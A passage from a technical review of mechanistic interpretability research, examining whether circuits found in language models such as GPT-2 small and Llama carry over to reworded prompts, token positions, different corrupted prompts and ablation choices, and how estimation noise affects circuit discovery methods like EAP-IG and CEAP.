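Overlap is a poor guide to whether a circuit will work on a reworded prompt. Only seven pairs of circuits fail on each other's prompts, and even these share most of their edges. The circuits for "10 + 50 =" and for a sum asked in words overlapped by only 0.35, yet each scored at least 0.90 on the other's prompts.

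### Cases where the circuit carries over

Rewording hardly matters among the three ways of asking for a sum in words. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, every circuit from one phrasing had a faithfulness of at least 0.96 on the other two. In sequence completion, all nine pairs transferred both ways, across all three models. Those versions differ in the pattern to match rather than in wording, but they show that a longer or more demanding prompt does not always need a new circuit.

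IOI also provided evidence before the 2026 studies. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 small circuit on prompts where it should fail. According to the usual explanation, the circuit discards the name that occurs twice. One type of prompt adds the sentence "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice and discarding the repeated name gives no clear answer. A longer version mentions "Mary" three times.

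They measured the average logit difference between the correct and incorrect names on 200 prompts of each type:

| Prompt | Full model | IOI circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit still strongly prefers the correct name, but on the longest prompts its preference is more than twice as strong as the full model's, so this preference is not evidence that the circuit explains the model. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the ablation. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive information only from the second "John", because the other tokens hardly mattered on ordinary prompts. With everything outside the circuit ablated, these heads cannot detect that "Mary" is repeated too, so the circuit always suppresses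 "John". In the full model, L8H6, which normally steers attention away from the repeated name, divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

Their better evidence is the new circuits they found for the altered prompts, which contained all the components of the original circuit and differed only by extra edges from the added words. The edge overlap was 92% for prompts with "Mary" twice and 85% for those with "Mary" three times. In GPT-2 small, then, the extra sentences changed the circuit's inputs much more than the circuit itself.

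Rai and colleagues' filler prompts are very similar, since they also repeat the correct name in an added clause. In GPT-2 small, the ordinary IOI circuit scored 0.61 on these prompts, slightly above the 0.56 of the filler prompts' own circuit. This agrees with Nainani and colleagues' finding of reuse, although neither score is high. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ordinary circuit scored 0.83 and the filler prompts' own circuit scored 0.98, so a larger model may add more to the circuit for the longer prompt.

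Changing the words while keeping the sentence pattern can also make circuits look different without changing how they work, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call "phantom specialization". When they varied how common the tokens in their copying task were, they found different edges for common and rare tokens. But edges found only with one group of tokens also improved performance on the others. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

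A control experiment tested whether the method could detect a real difference. It used small transformers trained on a task in which one cue means the model should copy from the prompt and another means it should answer from memory. On this task, the method found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main experiment on subject-verb agreement and got the same result in all five models. This result does not contradict Wu and colleagues' two groups, because they changed how common the words were, whereas Wu and colleagues changed the sentence pattern. Bayat Makou and colleagues also did not test whether the signals within an edge change, and Franco and colleagues found the clearest differences in those signals.

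### What decides whether rewording matters?

Rewording seems to matter most when it changes the cue that identifies the answer, or the path that information has to take. Name order changes whether the correct name can be identified by being second in the pair. In agreement prompts, when the decisive noun is moved away from the end, attention has to carry its number forward. Replacing names with labels such as "Person X" adds a cue, because the prompt then ends with "Person", the word that came just before each possible answer earlier in the sentence. This may be why that change caused failures in both directions in all three models.

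A different opening word or a rarer noun usually leaves the cue intact. So do different ways of asking for a sum, since the model still has to find two numbers and add them. But this explanation is only a rough guide. Rewriting "10 + 50 =" as a question in words changes both the position of the numbers and the word before the answer, yet the circuits transferred almost perfectly.

The explanation also gives no way to predict which cue a model will use. Pythia-160M's graphs varied with the surface wording, but wording had no clear effect on GPT-2 small's graphs. The effect of name order also differed between models. The ABBA circuit transferred poorly to BABA prompts in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the circuits transferred in both directions. Researchers therefore have to test a circuit on new phrasings separately in each model.

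The answer also depends on how much detail the circuit is meant to explain. If the claim is only that certain heads take part in IOI, it holds under most of the rewordings tested so far. A claim about how those heads identify the right name is less likely to hold, because the same head can receive a different signal when two names swap places.

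## Does it matter where in the prompt the tokens stand?

Rewording a prompt usually also moves information to different tokens. Most of the circuits compared so far cannot capture this, because they include each edge either at every token or at none. A transformer runs every attention head at every token, but a head that is essential at one token may do something irrelevant, or almost nothing, at the others.

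### One IOI sentence, token by token

Wang and colleagues worked out by hand where each step of the IOI circuit takes place. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the main steps are:

| Heads | Token where they act | Token they attend to | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-name heads | Second "John" | First "John" | This name has occurred before |
| Inhibition heads | Final "to" | Second "John" | Which name to avoid |
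| Name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | The answer |

The circuit can also detect the repetition through a previous-token head at "went" and induction heads at the second "John".

The edge from the duplicate-name heads to the inhibition heads matters at the second "John", where the inhibition heads collect the content they move. The edge from the inhibition heads to the name movers matters at the final "to". A position-free circuit treats all tokens alike, so it keeps both edges at all 14 tokens. This can include computations unrelated to the task. For example, "to" occurs twice in the sentence, so the heads that detect the second "John" may also detect the repeated "to".

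The problem is probably smaller when most of the relevant computation happens at one token. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored every edge separately at each token in their copying task. The last token accounted for 64% to 74% of the total attribution, depending on the model. The 17 tokens before the repeated text scored exactly zero, because the clean and corrupted prompts are identical up to that point.

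### Scoring an edge at each token

Information flow routes and attribution graphs already have separate nodes for each token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) adds such nodes to edge attribution patching, the simpler method that EAP-IG improves on. It scores edges between components at the same token in the original way, and adds edges for the information that a head moves from one token to another.

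To score one of these new edges, they replace a single query, key or value with its corrupted version and recompute the head's output at the token where it acts. If *z* is the original output, *z*\* the new one and *M* the measure of behaviour, then

$$\text{score} = (z^* - z)^\top\, \nabla_z M$$

Suppose a head at the final "to" puts 0.8 of its attention on the second "John" and 0.2 on "Mary". Replacing the value at "John" changes the head's output by 0.8 times the change in that value. Replacing the key at "John" instead changes the attention weights, perhaps to 0.3 and 0.7. The scores can therefore distinguish what a head moves from why it attends to a token.

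The resulting graphs are much larger. For IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, they average about 593,000 edges, 18 times as many as the position-free graph. In Llama-3-8B, they average about 26 million.

Methods that ignore token position usually sum an edge's scores over all tokens, which can distort the ranking. Positive and negative scores can cancel, and the sum favours edges with small effects at many tokens. For example, an edge that scores 2 at one token and 0 at another totals 2, so it ranks below an edge that scores 1.5 at both, which totals 3.

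To see how often token position matters, Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's edges on IOI in two ways: by their total absolute score and by their largest score at any one token. The top 1% lists from the two rankings differed in 17.5% of their edges, while lists made with the same rule from different subsets of the prompts differed in only 3.6%. Small effects at many tokens can add up to a real contribution, so this difference doesn't show which ranking is better. A better test is to check whether position-specific circuits are more faithful than circuits that ignore position.

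### Smaller circuits for the same faithfulness

Position matters, at least for small circuits. On greater-than in GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues report that position-specific circuits achieved similar faithfulness to circuits that ignore position, with "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges". Position-specific circuits also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on IOI, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. The main measure of faithfulness was the share of prompts on which the circuit's top prediction matched the full model's.

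Some of this gain comes from how one counts edges. A position-free circuit includes each edge at every token, so an edge that matters at one token of a 12-token greater-than prompt counts as 12 edges. This counting method can explain at most a twelvefold difference, and any gain beyond that has to come from choosing better edges.

The researchers also tested Llama-3-8B on Winobias, a set of sentences for measuring gender bias. In one example, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the task is to identify whom "she" refers to. They used only prompts where the model wrongly gave the stereotypical answer, here the nurse. Some small circuits often gave the correct answer, but the biased answer returned as the circuits grew. The effect was stronger in position-specific circuits. The researchers suggest that some components support both answers at once, so a small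 circuit can upset the balance between them.

### Comparing prompts of different lengths

Averaging position-specific scores over many prompts requires knowing which tokens correspond. This is easy for greater-than, where every prompt has the same number of tokens in the same roles. For other tasks, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, a list of labelled spans that appear in the same order in every prompt and together cover all its tokens. Their schema for the standard IOI sentence has nine spans:

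| Span | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Prefix | "When" |
| Correct name | "Mary" |
| Conjunction | "and" |
| Repeated name, first time | "John" |
| Next word | "went" |
| First action | "to the store," |
| Repeated name, second time | "John" |
| Second action | "gave a drink" |
| Last word | "to" |

Each span then acts as a single position. The score of an edge *e* between two spans is the sum of the corresponding token-level scores, averaged over the prompts *x* in the dataset *D*:

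$$g(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

Here *f*<sub>x</sub>(*e*) is the set of token-level edges in prompt *x* that run between the two spans. If one greater-than prompt is about a "war" and another about the "Black Plague", the event in each prompt can be labeled as the "subject" span. An edge from this span covers one token in the first prompt and at least two in the second. To test a circuit on a prompt, the method converts each edge in the circuit back into all the corresponding token-level edges. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) studies circuits for learning a task from examples in the prompt, and similarly treats each item as one position, however many tokens it has.

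Writing schemas by hand takes time and some knowledge of the studied model, so Haklay and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write them. Claude drafts three schemas, each from five prompts, and merges them into one. If the merged schema fits at least 80% of the 15 prompts, Claude uses it to label the whole dataset; otherwise, it starts again. In one version, Claude also receives gradient-based estimates of which tokens most affect the studied model's output.

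On greater-than, Claude put all four digits of the starting year into one span when it worked without gradients. With gradients, it separated the century from the last two digits, as the human schema does. Circuits from these schemas were about as faithful as those from human schemas, and slightly more faithful for IOI in Llama-3-8B. But the process was not fully reliable. In three runs without gradients on IOI in GPT-2 small, the share of prompts with valid labels was 48%, 92% and 89%. The researchers used the best of three runs for each task.

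### The first and eighth objects in a list

Position can also mean an item's place in a list. Rai and colleagues tested this with prompts that put eight objects in eight boxes ("The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H, ...") and end with an incomplete sentence such as "Box E contains the". They made eight versions that differ only in which box the last sentence names. In the corrupted prompts, the last sentence names a box that is not in the list.

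In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about that object but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The model itself was accurate at different positions, scoring 96% for the first object, 98% for the fourth and 99% for the seventh.

The circuits also shared fewer of their edges as the positions got farther apart. Circuits for neighbouring positions had an overlap of 0.60 to 0.76, at least as high as the 0.58 between circuits from two halves of the same version's prompts. Circuits for the first and eighth positions had an overlap of 0.41, so they still shared 58% of their edges.

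Because these circuits are position-free, a circuit for the first object should also work for the eighth if the model uses the same heads and edges for every object, only at different tokens. The drop to 0.27 suggests that the model uses partly different edges for the two objects.

In Qwen, the circuit for the first object fails for the eighth, but the circuit for the eighth works for the first. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither circuit works for the other object.

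### Three ways to find the right object

One possible explanation is that models have several ways to look up an item and rely on them to different degrees along the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found three:

- **Positional**: The model works out that box E belongs to the first pair, then retrieves the object from the first pair.
- **Lexical**: The model looks for the object whose token carries information about box E.
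- **Reflexive**: The object's token produces a pointer to itself, and the token for the box picks it up. When the question mentions the box, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it back to the object.

A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "The fan is in box E", which has the same word order as Rai and colleagues' prompts, "fan" comes before "E", so its token cannot carry information about the box. The lexical mechanism therefore cannot find the fan, and the model needs either the fan's place in the list or the pointer used by the reflexive mechanism, even though that mechanism seems roundabout.

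To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of prompts on which each mechanism would give a different answer. One prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer:

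| Mechanism | Information copied from the second prompt | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | "jam" |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | "ale" |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | "pie" |
| None of them | Nothing relevant | "tea" |

"Pie" is also the second prompt's correct answer, so the copied vector might have contained the answer itself rather than a pointer. To check, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which does not occur in the first. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the same layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. This supports the pointer explanation, because the model cannot use a pointer to a word that is missing from the prompt.

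With 20 pairs or triples in the list, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers in Gemma 2 2B. Its signal there was spread over neighbouring items, so the model needed the other mechanisms to pick out the right one. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and persisted when the wording of each item varied.

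They then built a simple formula for the score of each item *i*:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

The first term is a bell curve around *i*<sub>P</sub>, the item that the positional mechanism points to, and the curve is wider in the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms adds to the score of only one item, *i*<sub>L</sub> for the lexical mechanism and *i*<sub>R</sub> for the reflexive one. The lexical and reflexive weights also depend on these items' positions in the list.

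When the answer came first within its item, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's probabilities, where 1 means identical. Removing the lexical term lowered the similarity to 0.94, but removing the reflexive term lowered it to 0.69, as expected from the word-order argument. A version that put all the probability on the item at *i*<sub>P</sub> had a similarity of 0.42.

### Does this explain the gap between first and eighth?

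The position of the tokens in the prompt matters only partly. Rai and colleagues found that the overlap between circuits fell steadily with the distance between objects in the list. If the positional mechanism dominated at both ends, the circuits for the first and eighth objects should instead resemble each other more than either resembles a circuit from the middle. The middle of an eight-item list may also depend less on the other mechanisms, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional mechanism weakens there as the list grows.

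The two ends of the list may differ in how strongly they use the reflexive mechanism. In Gemma 2 2B, the learned lexical and reflexive weights were low at the beginning and rose at the end. If Qwen is similar, the circuit for the eighth object would contain more of the reflexive mechanism, while the circuit for the first would be mostly positional. This would explain why the eighth object's circuit works for the first but not the reverse. But those weights come from a different model, with 20 items and the answer in the middle of each item. It's also possible that different heads identify the first and last items, even though both count as positional.

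### Exact graphs are harder to compare

A position-specific graph describes one prompt more exactly, but comparing it with another prompt's graph means deciding which tokens correspond. Haklay and colleagues' schemas require the same spans in the same order, so they used two schemas for IOI prompts because the names appear in different orders. Putting both names into one span would allow a single schema, but it would mix the signals from the correct name and the repeated name.

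Position-specific circuits can also fail when relevant information appears in a new place in the prompt. For example, Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit missed the second "Mary" in Nainani and colleagues' altered prompts.

A position-specific comparison of the first and eighth objects would have the same problem. Matching the graphs token by token would make them look different even if the model did exactly the same thing later in the list. Grouping the tokens into spans (the earlier pairs, the relevant object, its box, the later pairs and the question) would align the two prompts, but it would also hide which of the earlier or later pairs a head attends to. That could matter if the model finds the object by its place in the list.

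## Does the corrupted prompt used for comparison change the circuit?

Most of the circuits compared so far come from contrastive methods, so each explains the difference between a clean and a corrupted prompt. Changing the corrupted prompt changes that difference, so the circuit can change even if the model, the clean prompt and the scoring method stay the same.

### Four ways to corrupt one IOI sentence

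Researchers have corrupted "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in at least four ways:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| Mary, John, Sally | Whether a name is repeated |
| Mary, John, Mary | Which name is repeated, so the answer becomes "John" |
| Alice, Bob, John | The names in the first clause, and whether a name is repeated |
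| Alice, Bob, Carol | All the names, and whether a name is repeated |

With "Sally", the two names that the model could copy stay the same, so the comparison isolates the detection of the repeated name and whatever depends on it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses this version. Wang and colleagues' original work on IOI used a version known as ABC, which changes all three names, so a head can also score highly because it carries the identity of a name.

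Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested the second and third versions on GPT-2 small. They ran the model on the corrupted prompt, restored the clean output of one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if the logit difference changed by an unusually large amount. They then checked which heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit they had found:

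| Type of head | Number of heads | Found with Mary, John, Mary | Found with Alice, Bob, John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative name movers, which push against the correct name | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inhibition heads | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Induction heads | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate-name heads | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The inhibition heads probably disappear from the circuit because the corrupted sentence no longer contains "Mary", so restoring these heads cannot direct the name movers to the right name. Restoring a name mover works with either corrupted prompt because its clean output already contains "Mary". Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different tokens in turn, although using both versions here still missed the two duplicate-name heads.

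Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) use this dependence deliberately in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*. They study models that solve logic puzzles step by step, choosing known facts and then a rule that applies to them. Two of their four corruptions affect the same token, where the model chooses its next fact. Changing a fact in the puzzle identifies heads that read the facts and choose among them. Changing the order of search in the worked examples identifies heads that pick up and apply the search strategy. The other two alter the rules, to find the heads that determine when to stop adding facts and those that choose a rule.

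Different corrupted prompts can reveal largely the same mechanism. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studies how ESM-3, a model of protein sequences, fills in a missing amino acid in a segment that occurs twice. The circuits found with several types of corruption shared a core of components, and the type of corruption affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism.

### Years ending in 01 and 00

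The usual corrupted prompt for greater-than replaces a year such as 1732 with 1701. Ferrando and Voita extracted information flow routes for both types of prompt in GPT-2 small and compared how often each head appeared. The frequencies hardly changed, and every head that was important for the original prompts was also important for the 01 prompts. When they used years ending in 00, the heads in the known greater-than circuit became less important.

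Ferrando and Voita argue that the model still has to find a larger number after 1701, because an ending such as 00 would be wrong. After 1700, almost any ending is valid, so there is little to compare. This explanation is plausible, but 1701 rules out only one more ending than 1700 does. The model may also treat 1700 differently because it is a round number or because the tokeniser splits it differently.

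They conclude that patching is fragile and its results subjective because the results depend on a template someone chose. But this experiment compared how often heads were active and did not use patching. As with the previous-token heads in IOI, how often heads are active does not show whether they pass on different information. A greater-than head promotes endings from 33 upwards after 1732, and from 02 upwards after 1701. Patching its output from the 1701 prompt into the 1732 prompt should make the endings from 02 to 32 more likely, which lowers the measured behaviour. Patching can therefore detect the head even though it does the same job on both prompts. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found their greater-than circuit with 01 prompts, and Zhang and Nanda recovered four of the same heads with 01 prompts.

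The broader point about dependence on the template is still right. One reply is that patching correctly answers a narrower question than "Which parts does the model use for greater-than?" With 01 prompts, the question is which parts make the output depend on the year being 1732 rather than 1701. This is a good defence if researchers can describe what the corruption removes and include that description in their claim, but it is weaker if they just call the result "the greater-than circuit".

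### Corrupting a prompt with noise

Some researchers add random noise to a word's embedding instead of replacing the word. The same defense is hard to make for this method, because the noise gives the model an input unlike anything in its training data.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word replacement. On the greater-than task, measured by logit difference, each method found five heads that helped, and both methods found three of the same heads. Noise also found three heads that seemed to reduce performance, while replacement found none.

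Zhang and Nanda's IOI results suggest that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as hiding the name. On clean prompts, the name movers give 58% of their attention to the correct name. When "Mary" replaces the second "John", they attend to "John" in much the same way. When noise hides the second "John", they give 26% of their attention to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Restoring the inhibition heads' values recovers the full logit difference after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words whenever a suitable replacement exists.

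Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the strength of the noise in GPT-2 small, using nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. They measured the overlap between pairs of circuits and calculated its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The coefficient peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2, so the overlap was least consistent across pairs at that amplitude.

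Méloux and colleagues conclude that the circuit depends on the size of the perturbation. The peak alone does not show how much the circuits found at amplitudes of 0.01 and 5 have in common. The peak may arise because moderate noise hides the decisive word in only some samples, while weak noise rarely hides it and strong noise nearly always does. Changing the amplitude from 0.2 to 0.5 does not obviously change the question about the model. Sensitivity to this choice is closer to what Ferrando and Voita mean by fragility.

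### What replaces the rest of the model?

Testing a circuit also requires a comparison, because something has to replace the activations outside it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders identified six choices that researchers make:

- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
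- the replacement value, such as zero, an average or the value on another prompt
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They compared seven earlier studies, and each differed from all the others in at least one of these choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, which originally had a faithfulness of 87%. Scores tended to fall when they used values from individual ABC prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token regardless of the positions in the circuit. Scores rose when they ablated edges instead of whole heads. Depending on the combination of these choices, the circuit scored from below 0% to above 100%. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with specific edges at specific tokens,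 had a median well over 100%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected component can inflate a circuit's score, because the components can then use connections the search did not select. For IOI, however, the stricter edge test gave the higher scores, so it is hard to predict whether a change in method will raise or lower the score.

A circuit's score even depends on whether the percentages are calculated before or after averaging. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The IOI circuit also scored substantially higher when Miller and colleagues calculated the percentages first. Results varied so much between prompts that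 the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Some of these differences reflect real differences in the task. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer built to follow a known program, which calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only each token's position, which is the same for every prompt. Replacing its value with the one from another prompt changes nothing, so the edge does not belong in the circuit. It does belong if the value is replaced with zero (zero ablation), because that removes the position information. Three automated search methods based on values from other prompts had seemed to make mistakes on this model and a similar one, because the reference circuits assumed zero ablation. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when the reference used the same kind of replacement as they did.

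The same applies to IOI. Zero ablation should keep the parts that make the model output a name at all. An average over other IOI prompts already supplies that information, so a circuit found that way may not need those parts. Miller and colleagues write, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology."

The replacement value also affects which circuit a search finds, though the effect varies by task. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on greater-than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Using values from the corrupted prompt gave a circuit of 16 edges, and using averages gave one of 28. The reported overlap of 0.57 means that the larger circuit contains all 16 edges of the smaller one. On subject-verb agreement, however, the two circuits had 25 and 24 edges and were almost identical.

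### What have benchmarks standardised?

Benchmark designers have mostly responded by choosing the corrupted prompts in advance. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues supply corrupted versions of each prompt because the "counterfactual input defines the task to a large extent". For example, if the corrupted IOI prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the correct name over a random name, rather than simply producing the correct name.

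MIB also fixes how to score a circuit. The measure is the difference in logits between the correct answers to the clean and corrupted prompts, and activations from the corrupted prompt replace everything outside the circuit. To avoid depending on one pruning threshold, MIB tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. If *f*(*C*<sub>k</sub>) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share *k* of the edges, then one of the two main scores is

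$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

One score is the circuit's average distance from the full model, so lower is better. The other is the area under the faithfulness curve, which is higher for circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that was based on MIB and kept its fixed pairs of prompts.

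Fixing the comparison makes methods easier to rank, but it also favours methods that use the same comparison. MIB includes a small model trained to carry out a known IOI circuit, which gives a second way to judge each method:

| Search method | Distance from GPT-2 small on IOI (lower is better) | Recovery of the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching, corrupted prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
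| Edge attribution patching, averages | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Edge attribution patching, learned constants | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The search that used the corrupted prompt did far better on the first test, as Mueller and colleagues expected, because that test uses the same replacement values. On the known-circuit test, it did slightly worse than the searches that used averages or learned constants. Information flow routes, which use no corrupted prompt, were also much closer to the other methods on the known-circuit test. These results come from only one small model, but they suggest that a method can score poorly on the main test partly because it measures something different from what the test measures.

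Work outside the benchmarks is also becoming more explicit about how prompts are corrupted. Rai and colleagues used ABC prompts for every version of IOI, so a change in the type of corruption is unlikely to explain the differences they found between versions. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, finds circuits using corruptions that change the answer, then uses corruptions that preserve it, such as paraphrases, to test whether a circuit survives a superficial change. It also warns users when a pair contains no useful contrast, and can report how much the corruption changes the model's behaviour. But there is still no single convention, since *Circuit Condensation* changes only one name in IOI prompts.

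### What a report of a circuit has to state

Readers can interpret a contrastive circuit only if the report describes the comparison as precisely as the circuit. At a minimum, they need to know:

- which tokens differ between the clean and corrupted prompts, and whether the correct answer changes
- how the researchers measured the behaviour, including which wrong answers they compared with the correct one
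- what replaced the ablated parts and, for an average, which prompts it covered
- whether they ablated components or edges, and at which tokens
- how they averaged the scores, and how much these varied between prompts.

The effect of the corruption can depend on the measure used. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, GPT-2 small gave the original answer a probability of only 0.0005 on ABC prompts. A head that suppresses that answer could hardly lower the probability further, so measuring probability revealed neither negative name mover. Both can still clearly affect the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

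It also helps to repeat the search with another reasonable corruption, or with several noise levels if no word replacement is possible. Researchers could then replace a claim about "the IOI circuit" with a more specific one about the heads that make GPT-2 small prefer "Mary" to "John" when the second clause begins with "John" rather than "Sally". Finding additional heads after changing all three names would not contradict that claim.

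## How much of the variation is estimation noise?

Two circuits can differ even when the model computes its answers in the same way, because both are estimates. The scoring method may misjudge an edge's effect, as gradient methods can when they approximate patching. An edge's average score also depends on which prompts are in the dataset. But some differences may be real, because the model may use different parts on different prompts.

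### Two edges near the cut-off

Suppose edges A and B have mean scores of 0.50 and 0.45 over all possible prompts for a task, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. The circuit has room for only one of them, which should be A. If the two scores vary independently, the chance that B ranks higher in a sample of *n* prompts is

$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{0.50 - 0.45}{\sqrt{(0.5^2 + 0.5^2)/n}}\right)$$

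where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The order reverses in about 24% of samples with 100 prompts and in about 1% with 1,000.

More data does not correct a systematic error in the scores. If the method scores A 0.10 too low on average, A's mean becomes 0.40. A larger sample then makes the wrong choice more certain.

More data also does not remove real differences between prompts. If A's effect were 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half, its standard deviation would be exactly 0.5. A large dataset would then give A a very stable score of 0.50, although its effect would not be 0.50 on any prompt.

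A single swap can also change more than one edge. After selecting edges, Hanna and colleagues remove any component that has no incoming or no outgoing edges left, and repeat this until no such components remain. If A was the only edge into a head, losing A also removes that head and all its outgoing edges.

### Exact and approximate scores

Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small on each IOI and greater-than prompt to separate approximation error from variation in the effects themselves. The resulting scores are exact for a given pair of clean and corrupted prompts, so an edge whose score varies mattered more on some prompts than on others. The standard deviation of an edge's exact score was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

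In the example above, A's standard deviation equals its mean, a ratio closer to that of the approximate scores. If exact scoring halved both standard deviations, the order of A and B would reverse in 8% of samples of 100 prompts instead of 24%. The approximate method would need four times as many prompts to match that precision. It would still use far less computation, because EAP takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, while exact scoring takes more than 32,000 runs. But the extra prompts help only if the errors average out across prompts.

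EAP's scores generally had both a smaller mean and a smaller standard deviation than the exact scores. The ratio of standard deviation to mean was higher because the mean shrank more, so part of what looks like noise could be systematic underestimation.

Even the exact scores can vary between prompts when the model works the same way on all of them. If the model prefers the right name twice as strongly on one prompt as on another, every edge's effect might double while the ranking of the edges stays the same. Méloux and colleagues measured the variation of each edge separately, so their figures would include this doubling.

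### Giving each gradient the right weight

Wu and colleagues found one source of approximation error in EAP-IG and developed a method to correct it, called conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in *K* steps and measure the gradient of the behaviour *M* at each step. For one entry *a* of the activation that an edge carries, with the value *a*<sup>k</sup> after *k* steps, EAP-IG computes

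$$I_{\text{IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}$$

and CEAP computes

$$I_{\text{Cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right)$$

An edge's score is the sum over all entries of its activation. EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, as if the activation moved equally far at each step. But the input passes through nonlinear layers before it reaches the edge, so the activation may hardly move at one step and move far at the next. CEAP multiplies each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step.

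Wu and colleagues constructed a case in which equal weights put two edges in the wrong order. Here it is in three steps, for edges C and D:

| Step | Movement of C | Gradient for C | Movement of D | Gradient for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

C moves furthest at the step where its movement has no effect on the output. Its true effect is therefore 0.33 + 0 + 0.33 = 0.67, while D's is 1. EAP-IG multiplies C's total movement of 1.67 by its average gradient of 0.67 and gets 1.11, so it ranks C above D, which scores 1. CEAP gives C a score of 0.67 and D a score of 1, which match their true effects.

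They also proved that CEAP always gets the order right if the output is a sum of separate branches, one for each edge. The residual stream is such a sum, but later layers transform it nonlinearly, so the proof doesn't guarantee the right order in a whole transformer.

The stability test used four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, and a circuit was found for each set. It covered IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement in four models: GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. Each template was also tested separately, so that real differences between templates would not count as noise. The overlap among CEAP's circuits was generally higher than among EAP-IG's, or at least as high.

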